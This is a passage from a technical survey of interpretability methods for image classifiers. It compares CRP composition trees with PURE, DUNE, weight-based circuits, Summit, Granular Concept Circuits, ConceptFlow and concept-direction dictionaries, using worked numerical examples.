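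CRP can treat a group of channels as one node by listing them together in the condition set. Inside a tree this is fairly safe, because edge relevances under the z⁺-rule cannot cancel as long as the upper channel has positive relevance. Grouping is riskier when choosing the root, because relevance in the last convolutional layer can have either sign. For "laptop", the negative relevance of channels 7 and 94 could cancel the positive relevance of channel 357, and a merged "button" node would then seem irrelevant even though the shape of the buttons strongly affected the decision.

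Merging channels can remove a distinction that an upper channel depends on, even where nothing cancels. An upper channel for remote controls might take nearly all its input from the round-button channels, and a node called "buttons" would hide that. A group is a good node only if its members have similar relevance for the channel above, which cannot be established from activation alone.

### One channel, several concepts

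By contrast, the reference examples for channel 350 of `features.26` showed that it responds to both cars and coarse patterns such as alligator skin. Achtibat and colleagues call this channel polysemantic. They distinguish it from a multifaceted channel, which responds to different forms of one concept. For example, an apple channel would be multifaceted if it responded to green, yellow and red apples, and to apples cut in half.

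Whether a channel holds one concept or several depends on how a viewer describes the images. The classes for which channel 350 is most relevant, such as cars and alligators, have little in common as objects but share the colour grey. Achtibat and colleagues therefore suggest that the channel is mainly about grey and texture, in which case it may hold one rather abstract concept. Reference examples alone cannot show which description is right, because the same pictures fit both.

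The lower channels that activate a channel provide further evidence of whether it holds one concept or several. If the channel receives its input from the same lower channels in pictures of cars and of alligators, it is probably detecting one property that both have. If the inputs differ, two separate detectors may feed into the channel. This comparison requires looking at images one at a time, because an average over images mixes the two cases.

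The following example uses invented numbers and three lower channels, for metal, scales and grey. Each entry is the amount the lower channel contributed to the upper one.

| Photograph | Metal | Scales | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Car 2 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Alligator 1 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Alligator 2 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Average | 2.75 | 2.75 | 4 |

Grey ranks first on average, although it ranks second in every photograph. A reader of the averages would also think that the channel combines metal with scales, which it never does. The averages depend on the mix of photographs. With nine pictures of cars for every alligator, metal would average 4.95, grey 4 and scales 0.55. A tree with two branches would then omit scales, and a reader could not tell from it that the channel responds to reptiles.

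### Sorting images by composition

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, use these differences in composition to split a channel. Several of them also worked on CRP. Their starting assumption is that each concept in a polysemantic channel has its own circuit, meaning a part of the network that computes it, and that the circuits happen to share one channel. (The paper speaks of neurons, but it ranks images by each unit's largest activation over all positions, as ActMax does for a channel.)

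The method has four steps:

1. Collect the 100 images that activate the channel most.
2. For each image, compute how much every unit of the layer below contributed to the channel's activation. The result is a list of numbers, one per lower unit.
3. Divide the 100 lists into groups with k-means, a standard algorithm that places each list in the group whose average, or centroid, is nearest.
4. Treat each group as a "virtual" neuron with its own reference examples.

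For the second step, Dreyer and colleagues multiply each lower activation by the gradient:

$$R_i = A_i\,\frac{\partial A_k}{\partial A_i}$$

Here $A_k$ is the activation of the unit being split and $A_i$ is the activation of a lower unit. When an active unit is a weighted sum followed by a ReLU, the gradient is the weight between the two units, so $R_i$ equals the contribution $z_{ik}$ from the LRP formulas. CRP gives the same value under the proportional rule when the calculation starts from the channel's own activation. PURE therefore sorts images by the first level of a composition tree, using no class and keeping the full list of lower units instead of only the top few.

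In the example with cars and alligators, k-means with two groups would find the centroids (5.5, 0, 4) and (0, 5.5, 4). A new photograph with contributions of 4, 1 and 3 lies much closer to the first, so the channel is acting as a car detector there. A node of a tree could then be named after the photograph's group instead of having the channel's overall name.

Dreyer and colleagues applied the method to the penultimate layer of ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, trained on ImageNet. This layer has 512 units in ResNet-34 and 2,048 in ResNet-50. Some of the units they split in ResNet-50 hold concepts with no obvious connection. One responds to printed letters and to orcas, and another to badgers and to the ketchup and mustard on hot dogs. Other units seem to hold a single concept, such as chains or seashores.

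To estimate how common polysemantic units are, they cropped each reference example to the part that mattered and converted the crop into a vector with CLIP. They used k-means to divide each unit's vectors into two groups, then measured the average distance within the groups and between them. A large difference means that the crops fall into two visually distinct sets, which was clearly the case for a few hundred of the 2,048 units in ResNet-50. They also examined five random units and judged three of them polysemantic, one of which seemed to hold three concepts. Five units are too few for an estimate, but that last unit shows a weakness of the method, because k-means returns two groups even if a unit has three concepts or only one.

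### How well the groups match what people see

Dreyer and colleagues compared PURE with an earlier method by O'Mahony and colleagues, which groups the same images by the activations of all units in the channel's own layer. They also compared it with grouping the crops by appearance, using DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. They treated DINOv2 as a near-ideal case because it worked directly on the crops, while PURE and the activation-based method used only the network's response to the full images.

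Measured by CLIP distances, PURE separated the crops better than the activation-based method and nearly as well as DINOv2. It also beat the activation-based method in all three networks when the number of groups was three, four or five. With more groups, the images within each group became more alike, but the groups often moved closer together. Dreyer and colleagues take this as a sign that most units hold roughly one concept.

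In a second test, Dreyer and colleagues compared pairs of crops from the 50 most activating images of every unit, checking whether crops that CLIP placed close together also had similar compositions. Similarity in CLIP correlated more strongly with similarity in composition than with similarity in activations. A unit that responds to vegetation on the horizon illustrates a possible reason. Some of its images also contain aeroplanes or boats, which change the layer's activations and so make the images look less alike. These objects contribute little to the unit, so its composition leaves them out.

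In some cases, however, CLIP is a questionable standard. One unit responds to triangular shapes, which occur in both toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP separates the dogs from the windmills, although the unit seems to respond to the same property in both, so a method that correctly kept them together would score worse. Dreyer and colleagues ask whether the aim should be to separate images that look different to a person or images that differ for the network. Their scores measure the first kind of separation, but a composition tree requires the second.

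PURE makes errors too. One unit had many images of lacewings and another had many of buckeyes. In each case, the images of that class had such similar compositions that PURE put them in a separate group, which CLIP did not do. PURE also looks only one layer down, so it would not separate two concepts that use the same units in that layer but different ones further below.

More generally, the method's assumption that different compositions mean different concepts can fail. A unit for dogs' heads could take its input from one lower channel when the head faces left and from another when it faces right. Its images would form two groups with clearly different compositions, yet most people would say that it encodes one concept. Different compositions show that different lower channels can produce the same activation. A person, or a model such as CLIP, still has to examine the images to decide whether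 the concepts differ.

### Relevant subspaces

PURE divides one channel at a time, so it cannot recover a concept that is spread over several channels. In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) look for such concepts in several subspaces of an intermediate layer. A subspace is the set of points that one or more directions can reach, such as a plane through a room. Each subspace is meant to capture a distinct activation pattern, and the method divides the explanation of a prediction among the subspaces instead of among channels.

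Older techniques can also find directions without regard to the axes. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the data vary most. Independent component analysis (ICA) searches for statistically independent directions, often using kurtosis, a measure of how much rare extreme values dominate a distribution. Neither considers whether the rest of the network uses the directions it finds. Chormai and colleagues adapt the principles of both in two methods, principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) and disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA), which maximise relevance instead of quantities such as variance or kurtosis.

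A layer with two channels, F and G, shows what this changes. Suppose that the class score is F − G, and that three images have these activations:

| Image | F | G | F + G | F − G (score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 11 | 1 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 17 | 3 |

The sum of F and G varies far more than their difference, perhaps because both channels respond to the brightness of the picture, so PCA would give a direction close to F + G. But the score does not change when F and G rise by the same amount. Splitting the activations into parts along F + G and F − G would therefore assign the whole score to the F − G part. A search for relevance would find F − G, which no single channel represents.

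The example also shows that explaining a simple computation in terms of channels can be awkward. For the third image, LRP assigns 10 to F and −7 to G. A tree would show two large opposing contributions, although the network uses only F − G, which is 3. With F − G as a unit, the tree would show a single contribution of 3.

Using directions instead of single channels helps with redundant and polysemantic channels, since one direction can combine several channels, and several directions can use the same channel for different purposes. Unlike channels, however, directions have to be found by a search, and the result depends on the images and the relevance calculation used. Directions also need names, just as channels do, and a subspace that contributes strongly to predictions may still mean nothing to a person.

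### Splitting the channel inside the network

PURE's virtual neurons exist only as groups of images, so a researcher cannot set one to zero or synthesise an image that maximises it. Hesse and colleagues instead replace a polysemantic channel with real channels that together compute the same total. Like PURE, they use the contributions of the layer below, but they group images by class label.

Their method first finds channels that are relevant to at least two classes. For each of these classes, it averages the contributions of all lower-layer channels to the channel, then computes the cosine similarity between the averages. The channel counts as polysemantic if the similarity is below a threshold, which they set to 0.5. In the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50, for example, channel 1660 is relevant to both "digital clock" and "cauliflower". The similarity between its two average compositions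 is 0.47, only just below the threshold even though the two kinds of object are very different.

To split the channel, Hesse and colleagues divide its inputs into those that matter mainly for the first concept, those that matter mainly for the second, and the rest. If these three groups contribute $a$, $b$ and $s$, the original channel computes $a+b+s$ before the ReLU. The first new channel computes $a+s$ and the second $b+s$. Since $s$ now counts twice, a third, residual channel computes $s$ and enters the sum with a weight of −1:

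$$(a+s)+(b+s)-s = a+b+s$$

The layers above receive the same value as before, so the network's predictions do not change.

On average across all the channels that met their criterion, the two new channels responded to images of their own concepts at 114% and 125% of the original activation, and to images of the other concept at −9% and −21%. The residual channel stayed close to zero, so it left little to interpret separately. In synthetic images for the two halves of channel 1660, the clock and the cauliflower appeared more clearly separated, although some cauliflower texture remained in the clock image. Hesse and colleagues suggest that this texture may come from inputs shared by the two new channels.

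Because the method relies on class labels, it would miss a channel that responds to two unrelated things within one class. Hesse and colleagues expect it to work better in later layers, where concepts are closer to the classes. It also handles only two concepts at a time.

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for labels. Like PURE, it groups a unit's strongest responses by the contributions of the layer below, but it treats each position in an image separately. It first scales every vector of contributions to the same length, so that the groups reflect which lower units took part and not how strong the response was. The grouping algorithm, HDBSCAN, determines the number of groups from the data and can leave out ambiguous cases.

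DUNE then creates one subunit for each group and divides the original weights among them. If a lower unit clearly matters most for one group, that group's subunit gets the whole weight. If several groups stand out, their subunits share it, and if none does, all the subunits get equal parts. In the first car photograph from the table above, metal contributed 5 and grey 4. The car subunit would receive all of the metal and half of the grey, totalling 7, and the reptile subunit would receive the other 2. Together they equal the original channel's 9, without a residual channel.

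Bağcı and colleagues tested DUNE mainly on DINOv2, a vision transformer. This type of network cuts an image into patches and processes a list of numbers for each, so its units are not the output of convolutional filters. The methods they compared DUNE with included several sparse autoencoders and semi-NMF, which approximates a layer's activations as sums of a fixed set of patterns. They allowed each method up to eight times as many units as the original layer.

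| Units | Coherence of top images | Predictability from one concept | Preferred by AI judges | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.2 | 10.5 | 42.8% | 84.3% |
| Semi-NMF | 51.2 | 25.7 | 78.1% | 78.3% |
| Archetypal sparse autoencoder | 51.6 | 33.0 | 55.8% | 81.3% |
| Matching Pursuit sparse autoencoder | 56.9 | 31.8 | 57.0% | 82.9% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 66.9% | 84.3% |

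The coherence score measures the similarity between the network's representations of a unit's top 100 images. The judges' column gives the share of comparisons in which three models that can interpret images rated one method's top images as more coherent than another's. They rated semi-NMF higher than DUNE, but semi-NMF lowered accuracy by six percentage points because it only approximates the layer. DUNE caused no loss of accuracy because its subunits add up to the original units.

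The predictability score most directly measures how well a single concept describes a unit. It is the correlation between the unit's actual activations on new images and the activations predicted from the concept that best explains the unit. DUNE more than tripled the original units' score, but the average correlation was still only about 0.34, so one concept leaves most of a subunit's behaviour unexplained.

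DUNE cannot yet split the channels in the published VGG-16 trees, because it covers only fully connected layers and convolutions with 1 × 1 filters, while VGG-16's convolutions use 3 × 3 filters. It also splits each unit independently, so if six channels each hold a little of the same concept, DUNE may produce six subunits that encode it, with the concept's relevance spread over all of them. Bağcı and colleagues mention that one could remove such duplicates by checking which subunits are correlated, but the remaining subunits would no longer add up exactly to the original layer.

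## Composition for one image, for a class and for the whole model

Saying that a car channel is composed of wheels and windows can mean that they activated the channel in one photograph, that they usually activate it in photographs of cars, or that the network's weights make the channel respond to them. A CRP tree supports only the first claim. This is true even when the calculation starts from a class score, because the class only determines how much each position in that photograph counts. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026), which examines vision transformers, gives the example of a link from "barking" to "dog" that may be present in some pictures of dogs and absent in others.

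A small example shows how far the answers can differ. Suppose that a car channel has one position and takes its input from four lower channels:

$$\text{car} = 3\cdot\text{headlight} + 2\cdot\text{window} + 1\cdot\text{wheel} - 2\cdot\text{fur}$$

A researcher has ten photographs of cars. Eight are side views, in which the window channel has an activation of 2 and the wheel channel has 6. One is a front view, in which the headlight channel has an activation of 2 and the window channel has 1. In the last photograph, a hedge hides everything except the windows, and the window channel has an activation of 3. All other activations are zero.

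| Lower channel | Weight | Average contribution in the ten photographs | Contribution in the photograph with the hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlight | 3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Window | 2 | 4.0 | 6 |
| Wheel | 1 | 4.8 | 0 |
| Fur | −2 | 0 | 0 |

Headlights have the largest weight but are rarely active in these photographs. Wheels have a small weight but high activations, so they rank first on average. Windows rank first in the photograph with the hedge. The effect of fur appears only in the weight column, because none of the photographs contains any. A researcher would need that column to predict the effect of a dog leaning out of the car window.

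Adding up CRP's edge relevances over many images can also give class averages, although an average may describe a mixture that occurs in no single image. CRP cannot recover the weights, because a lower channel receives no relevance in images where it is inactive.

### Reading the weights

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) looked for composition directly in the weights of InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They call a set of features and the weights between them a circuit. A feature is a direction in a layer, often a single channel. To read a circuit, a researcher works out what the channels of two layers respond to and then examines the weights that connect them. The lower channel excites the upper one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

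One of their examples is a car detector in `mixed4c`, a layer in the second half of the network, which combines windows, wheels and car bodies. Its weights for windows are positive at the top of the filter and its weights for wheels are positive at the bottom, so the channel responds to windows above wheels. A composition tree does not show this arrangement, because an edge relevance is a sum over positions. The percentages could be the same for a channel that responds to windows and wheels in any arrangement.

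The weights also show inhibition, which the z⁺-rule leaves out. In an earlier layer, Olah and colleagues found channels that detect curves of a particular orientation. Simpler curve detectors in the layer below excite such a channel if their orientation is similar and inhibit it if their orientation is opposite. To check this interpretation, the researchers set all the weights of a curve-detecting circuit by hand, and the hand-set circuit behaved much like the original.

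Analysing a single photograph can reveal only part of how a channel is composed, as a circuit for dogs' heads illustrates. Over three layers, the network has separate channels for heads facing left and heads facing right, and each group inhibits the other. Both groups then feed channels that respond to a head facing either way. In a photograph of a dog facing left, a CRP tree for one of these final channels would mainly show the left-facing inputs. The right-facing inputs would have little or no relevance, although the weights give them an equivalent role.

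Weights alone do not show how active the lower channels are, which is why wheels ranked third by weight in the example above. They are also hard to interpret across more than one layer. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual approach, which is to multiply the weights of successive layers and ignore the ReLUs between them. The results, called expanded weights, can be misleading because contributions through different channels can cancel. Suppose a channel X excites A with a weight of 1 and inhibits B with a weight of −1, and both A and B excite C with a weight of 1. The expanded weight from X to C is 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 0, but in an image where only A is active, X still contributes to C through A. Voss and colleagues found such cancellation in channels that detect the boundaries of objects.

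Another difficulty is the number of weights. Researchers usually look at the largest ones, and Voss and colleagues say they do not know how much the many small ones matter. Polysemantic channels make individual weights harder to interpret. In the layer after `mixed4c`, InceptionV1 spreads its car feature over several channels that mainly detect dogs. If a channel with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships between concepts and does not show which of them the network uses.

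Examining one image at a time avoids part of this problem, since most of those meanings are absent from any given picture. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) say they studied graphs of single examples for a similar reason, to avoid interference weights, which are connections that arise because unrelated features share the same neurons. They regard these weights as a central obstacle to extending explanations of single examples to the whole model.

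### Counting over a class

*Summit* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) also used InceptionV1 and built a graph for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Its program runs all the images of a class through the network and counts, for each channel, the images in which that channel is among the most active in its layer. To select these channels for an image, the program ranks the layer's channels by their largest activation and takes them from the top until they account for 3% of the layer's total.

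The program then measures the influence of each lower channel on each upper one. It applies the corresponding part of the upper channel's filter to the lower channel and takes the largest value in the resulting map of contributions. For each image, it records the five lower channels with the most influence on each upper channel. The weight of the edge between two channels is the number of images in which the lower channel was among the upper channel's five.

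Finally, Personalized PageRank, an algorithm that scores the nodes of a graph by their connections, combines the two counts. The published graph keeps the highest-scoring channels of each layer. Computing the graphs for all classes took less than a day on a machine with eight graphics cards.

The graph for "tench", a fish, contained many channels for fingers, hands and people. Channels for fish bodies and scales appeared only from a middle layer onwards. Hohman and colleagues checked the training images and found that most show a person holding the fish. The graph for "lionfish", a venomous fish that people do not normally hold, had no channels for people. It had channels for stripes and quills, which feed a channel for orange fish in water. The graphs for black and brown bears shared many channels in earlier layers and had separate channels for fur colour in later ones.

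A CRP tree of one tench photograph might include a hand, but a reader would not know whether this was typical. Summit is better at showing what is typical of a class than what the network uses, because neither of its counts involves the class score. A hand channel that is active in most photographs of tench will enter the graph even if it contributes nothing to the score for "tench". Hohman and colleagues had a version of this problem with five channels that had high activations for every class, one of them because it responded to the frame of the image. They had to exclude these channels and compute all the graphs again. They suggest LRP relevance as a possible replacement for activation.

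Counting also discards the size of each contribution. If a program recorded only the largest input in each of the ten car photographs, wheels would have a count of 8, and windows and headlights a count of 1 each. But windows contributed 4.0 on average, almost as much as wheels, while headlights contributed only 0.6. Summit keeps five inputs instead of one, which makes this problem less likely to matter but does not remove it.

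### Granular Concept Circuits

In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) return to single images but build their graphs in the opposite direction to CRP, starting from a lower channel and following its effects upwards. Each starting channel gets a separate circuit, so one photograph can have many.

Two scores determine which channels the method connects. The Neuron Sensitivity Score, $S_{NS}$, measures how much an upper channel depends on a lower one in the chosen image. The program sets the lower channel $c$ to zero and records how far the activation of each channel $i$ in the next layer falls:

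$$\tilde S_i = \max\bigl(0,\; a_i - \hat a_i\bigr), \qquad S_{NS,i} = \frac{\tilde S_i}{\sum_k \tilde S_k}$$

Here $a_i$ is the normal activation and $\hat a_i$ the activation without channel $c$. If removing $c$ increases an upper channel's activation, the score is zero, so the method leaves out inhibition, as the z⁺-rule does.

The Semantic Flow Score, $S_{SF}$, compares the images that activate the two channels most strongly across the dataset. If $T_c$ is the set of top images for the lower channel $c$ and $T_i$ the set for the upper channel $i$, the score is the share of $T_c$ that also belongs to $T_i$:

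$$S_{SF,i} = \frac{|T_c\cap T_i|}{|T_c|}$$

Two channels that share 4 of their top 10 images have a score of 0.4. Kwon and colleagues added this score because a strong dependence can connect channels that seem to have nothing in common.

The procedure for one image is as follows:

1. Find the channels whose activation for this image is in the top 1% of their activations across all images. Each of them is a root.
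2. Compute $S_{NS}$ from the root to every channel of the next layer. Keep the channels with exceptionally high values, using a statistical method for extreme values to set the threshold.
3. Of these, keep the channels whose $S_{SF}$ is above the average for their layer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 from each new channel until there are no further connections.
5. Do the same for every other root.

A photograph of a scoreboard gave 17 circuits in ResNet-50, including ones for the sky, flags and a clock. For a peacock, one circuit led from broad blue tones to blue scales and then to blue patterns on decorative objects.

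The sensitivity score $S_{NS}$ and edge relevance both express a connection as a share, but of different totals. In the toy network from the beginning, A contributes 3 to P, while B contributes 1 to P and 1 to Q. CRP gives A 75% of P's relevance and B 25%. The sensitivity score from A to P is 1, because A affects only P, and the score from B to P is 0.5. If A contributed only 0.1 to P, its score would still be 1. A thick line in one of these circuits therefore means that the upper channel receives much of the lower channel's effect, not that the lower channel makes up much of the upper one.

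Setting a channel to zero can distinguish neurons that the z⁺-rule treats alike. In the earlier example, the rule gave the same result for a neuron that activates only for wood and feathers together as for one that responds to either. Removing the wood reduces the first neuron's activation to zero but the second's only by half. $S_{NS}$ loses part of this advantage because it divides the drop in activation by the effects on other upper channels instead of comparing it with the neuron's own activation.

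The second score requires an edge to matter in the photograph and the channels it connects to share top images across the whole dataset. This favours connections between channels that represent similar things. If the top images for a wheel channel mostly show bicycles and those for a car channel show cars, the method may drop the connection even though the wheel helped to activate the car channel. The published circuits fit this reading, since the peacock example follows the colour blue through successive refinements rather than assembling a bird from its parts. In ResNets, where Kwon and colleagues treat each block as a layer, the skip connections may also carry a concept upwards with little change.

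To test the circuits, the researchers set all the channels in an image's circuits to zero and measured the class score before the softmax. They compared this with zeroing the same number of channels chosen at random or from outside the circuits. The table gives averages over 100 ImageNet images.

| Network | Nothing removed | Circuits removed | Random channels removed | Channels outside the circuits removed |
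|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 17.17 | 6.41 | 15.66 | 16.12 |
| ResNet-101 | 17.46 | 6.18 | 13.80 | 14.58 |
| VGG-19 | 20.94 | 12.93 | 19.03 | 19.93 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 12.95 | 15.01 | 15.88 |

In three transformer networks, removing the circuits lowered average accuracy from 73.57% to 39.72%, while removing random units lowered it only to 72.76%. The circuits clearly contain channels that matter for accuracy. But every circuit starts from a channel with an unusually strong response to the image, and removing such channels would probably do more damage than removing random ones even if the connections between them were wrong. Comparing the circuits with equally active channels would test the two scores better.

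In a separate experiment on the last block of ResNet-50, removing the edges with the highest $S_{NS}$ lowered performance and inserting them raised it. Performance changed slightly more steeply with an earlier gradient-based method by Rajaram and colleagues, which finds one circuit for a set of images. In a study with 33 participants, more than 90% found the connections appropriate. This shows that the circuits look plausible, but people may also find a wrong connection plausible if the two channels have similar pictures.

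Kwon and colleagues also applied their method to an image of a schipperke, a small black dog, that ResNet-50 had misclassified as a soccer ball. Setting a circuit related to soccer balls to zero raised the score for the correct class. One could also look for the cause of the error with CRP, by starting from the "soccer ball" score and dividing it among the channels below.

The Granular Concept Circuit paper criticises CRP for considering only relevance between pairs of adjacent layers. This is true of a single edge, but a CRP condition set can isolate a whole path by naming a channel in each of several layers. The more important difference is that CRP can connect a path to a class score, while a Granular Concept Circuit can include concepts that have no effect on the class. The Granular Concept Circuit method also works with several images at once, which revealed a "radiant" pattern common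 to daisies and peacocks, and a wheel concept common to tanks, minibuses and moving vans.

One image may also have more than one valid circuit. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that a concept can be spread over several paths. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) finds that several partly overlapping circuits in a vision transformer can produce similar behaviour, and suggests treating the result of a search as a distribution over plausible circuits.

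### ConceptFlow

In the methods described so far, people name the channels after looking at pictures. In *ConceptFlow*, Mu, Dou and colleagues (2025) instead start with a fixed list of concepts and look for them in each filter. They labelled two datasets for this purpose. One contains handwritten digits, with 21 concepts on three levels: strokes, local shapes such as corners, and the digits themselves. The other contains pictures of ten kinds of animal, with 49 concepts on four levels: colours and textures, body parts, physical traits and habits, and the animal's identity.

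The networks are small binary classifiers, with three convolutional layers for the digits and five for the animals. They distinguish even from odd digits with 99.6% accuracy and carnivores from herbivores with 83.9%. Mu and colleagues trained them together with a module that compares an image's features with the listed concepts and gives each concept an attention score. The method therefore cannot explain an existing VGG-16 without new labels and further training.

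To find the concepts for one filter, the researchers use a visualisation program to produce a picture of the patterns the filter has learned. They overlay this picture on the original image, run the result through the network, and read off the attention scores. Repeating this for many images gives a list of scores for each concept in each filter, one per image.

An edge then depends on how similarly two such lists rise and fall. For concept $i$ in a lower filter and concept $j$ in a filter of the next layer, Mu and colleagues compute Spearman's rank correlation:

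$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_s d_s^2}{S(S^2-1)}$$

where $S$ is the number of images and $d_s$ is the difference between the two ranks of image $s$. Suppose "cornered shape" in the lower filter ranks four images 1, 2, 3, 4, and "digit 7" in the upper filter ranks them 1, 2, 4, 3. The squared differences add up to 2, so $\rho = 1 - 12/60 = 0.8$. If the absolute value of $\rho$ exceeds a chosen threshold, the method draws a flow from "cornered shape" to "digit 7". It considers only the concepts with the highest scores in each filter.

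The correlations between two filters form a matrix with one row for each lower concept and one column for each upper concept. Dividing each row by its sum gives what the paper calls a concept transition matrix, and the paper treats each entry as the probability of moving from a lower concept to an upper one. K-means then groups the matrices of many filter pairs into a few typical ones. For the digit 7, the typical matrices lead from vertical strokes and curves to a cornered shape, and then to the digit. For seals, they lead from "black" and "furry" to "is seal" through body parts such as tails and claws, and through "quadrupedal".

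This summarizes a set of images, so it is closer to Summit than to a CRP tree. Unlike both, it computes an edge without using the weights between the two filters. Two filters that both respond to sevens could have a correlation of 1 even if the weight between them were zero. The absolute value adds another ambiguity, because it also counts a flow between two concepts when one weakens whenever the other strengthens.

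Mu and colleagues find many flows from a higher-level concept to a lower-level one, such as from a digit to a stroke, and take them as evidence of communication in both directions. But these networks pass activations only upwards during a prediction. A digit in one layer can correlate with a stroke in the next because the two occur in the same pictures.

The researchers tested the edges by setting the corresponding weights to zero. On the digits, removing a few made little difference, but removing nearly 30% reduced accuracy to about 50%, the level of guessing. When they removed almost 95% of the connections without a concept flow, accuracy was still around 60%. This is evidence that the correlations pick out connections that matter in that network. The evidence would be stronger if the two groups had weights of the same size, since removing large weights usually does more harm whatever they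 represent.

On the animal pictures, removing the concept flows did not cause the steepest decline, but accuracy eventually fell to 40%. Mu and colleagues note that this is worse than guessing and conclude that the removal disrupted essential semantic structure. But the two classes are split 60 to 40, so a network that assigned every picture to the smaller class would also score 40%.

The lines in all these diagrams look alike but stand for different quantities:

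| Method | What a line between two units measures | Images behind it |
|---|---|---|
| CRP tree | Share of the upper channel's relevance that the lower one receives | One |
| Weight-based circuit | How strongly the lower channel can excite or inhibit the upper one | None |
| Summit | Number of images in which the lower channel was a leading input | A class |
| Granular Concept Circuit | Share of the lower channel's effect that reaches the upper one | One, filtered by top images from the dataset |
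| ConceptFlow | How closely two concepts rise and fall together | A set of labelled images |

### Parts and kinds

Papers use the term "concept hierarchy" both for parts of a whole, as a wheel is part of a car, and for kinds within a category, as a husky is a kind of dog. *HINT* (Wang, Lee and Qi) studies the second. It takes its categories from WordNet, a database of relations between words, and looks for channels that respond to general categories, such as "mammal" and "animal", that were not among the training labels.

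For each category, Wang and colleagues use heatmaps to find the positions in a layer that matter for it. They then train a linear classifier to separate these positions from those of other categories and the background. A channel's score for the category is its Shapley value, here the average change in the classifier's output when the channel is added to random groups of other channels. This accounts for channels that may be useful only in combination with others.

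In `features.30` of VGG-19, channel 445 contributed most to "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal" and "carnivore", and also contributed to "canine". Channel 199 contributed to both "bird" and "car", and the bird classifier responded to the wheels of cars. The general categories become easier to detect in higher layers. The classifier for "mammal" scored 0.04 in `features.10`, 0.46 in `features.20` and about 0.8 in `features.30`, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms.

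These results show which channels in each layer carry information about mammals, but not which lower channels that information came from. HINT has no edges between channels in different layers. Wang and colleagues also state that it cannot find channels for anything below the classification labels in the hierarchy. It can therefore connect a channel to "canine" but not to "ear" or "snout", which are the kind of concepts a composition tree contains.

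An edge in a composition tree can mean that the lower concept is a part of the upper one or a special case of it. Eyes, fur and a snout are parts of a dog's head, but in the circuit that Olah and colleagues describe, channels for left-facing and right-facing heads, which are two kinds of head, feed the same upper channel. Edge relevance is calculated in the same way for both relations, so a reader can tell which one an edge expresses only from the channels' names.

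## Linking concept directions instead of channels

A composition tree has one node per channel, so a concept spread over many channels has no node of its own, and the concepts in a polysemantic channel share a node. Several methods therefore use concept directions as nodes, and describe the activation vector at each position as a mixture of a few directions. Unlike with channels, researchers first have to find the directions. They also need a new formula for the edges, because the network stores weights only between channels.

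### How the choice of nodes changes a tree

Suppose that a lower layer has two channels, F and G, with activations of 5 and 4 at some position, and that an upper channel H computes

$$H = 2F - G = 10 - 4 = 6$$

With channels as nodes and the proportional rule, F has an edge of 10 and G an edge of −4.

Now suppose that fur activates F twice as strongly as G, and that stripes activate G twice as strongly as F. Writing F's value first, the direction for fur is (2, 1) and the direction for stripes is (1, 2). The two directions are oblique, meaning that they do not meet at a right angle. The layer's activations are a mixture of two units of fur and one of stripes:

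$$(5, 4) = 2\cdot(2, 1) + 1\cdot(1, 2)$$

A unit of fur adds 2 · 2 − 1 = 3 to H, and a unit of stripes adds 2 · 1 − 2 = 0, so fur accounts for all 6 units of H. A single branch replaces two large opposing ones, as in the earlier example where only F − G mattered.

LRP can also produce the second tree. A program inserts an extra layer below F and G, with one neuron for fur and one for stripes. The layer's weights rebuild F and G from these two neurons. Fur supplies 4 of the 5 units of F and 2 of the 4 units of G, so it receives a relevance of (4/5) · 10 + (2/4) · (−4) = 6. Stripes receive (1/5) · 10 + (2/4) · (−4) = 0. Edge relevance still works when the lower nodes are directions, as long as the directions rebuild the activations exactly.

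The result depends on the whole set of directions, however. Suppose a researcher keeps the fur direction but replaces the one for stripes with (0, 1), which is channel G alone. Then

$$(5, 4) = 2.5\cdot(2, 1) + 1.5\cdot(0, 1)$$

and fur contributes 7.5 to H, while the other direction contributes −1.5. The network, the picture and the fur direction are the same as before, but fur's edge has grown by a quarter. This cannot happen with channels, because a channel's activation does not depend on which other channels a researcher has chosen.

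When the upper node is a direction too, the calculation also needs a measure of how strongly that direction is present, and there is more than one such measure when directions are oblique. The coefficients above are 2 for fur and 1 for stripes, while the projections, which measure how far the activation vector extends along each direction, are about 6.3 and 5.8. Fur is therefore twice as strong as stripes by coefficient but only slightly stronger by projection, because the directions overlap and each projection includes part of the other concept.

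### Finding the directions

To find directions, researchers collect activation vectors from many images and fit a dictionary to them. A dictionary is a list of directions whose weighted sums approximate the vectors.

The simplest technique is to cluster the activation vectors with k-means and use each cluster's centroid as a direction. A variant, bisecting k-means, starts with all the vectors in one cluster and splits clusters in two until it reaches a chosen number. Since a centroid is an average of real activations, a researcher can look up the image regions whose activations are closest to it.

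Matrix factorisation stacks the vectors into a matrix $X$ and looks for two smaller or sparser matrices with $X \approx UV^T$, where $V$ holds the directions and $U$ the coefficients. Dictionary learning is a form of matrix factorisation that favours coefficients of zero. Once the directions are fixed, a method called the Lasso can find the coefficients $\mathbf{u}$ for a vector $\mathbf{x}$ by minimising

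$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \mathbf{x} - V\mathbf{u}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert_1$$

The first term measures the error, and the second is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. A larger λ leaves fewer directions in the mixture. The Lasso also works with directions from clustering, which by itself only assigns each vector to one centroid.

A sparse autoencoder learns to compute the coefficients directly:

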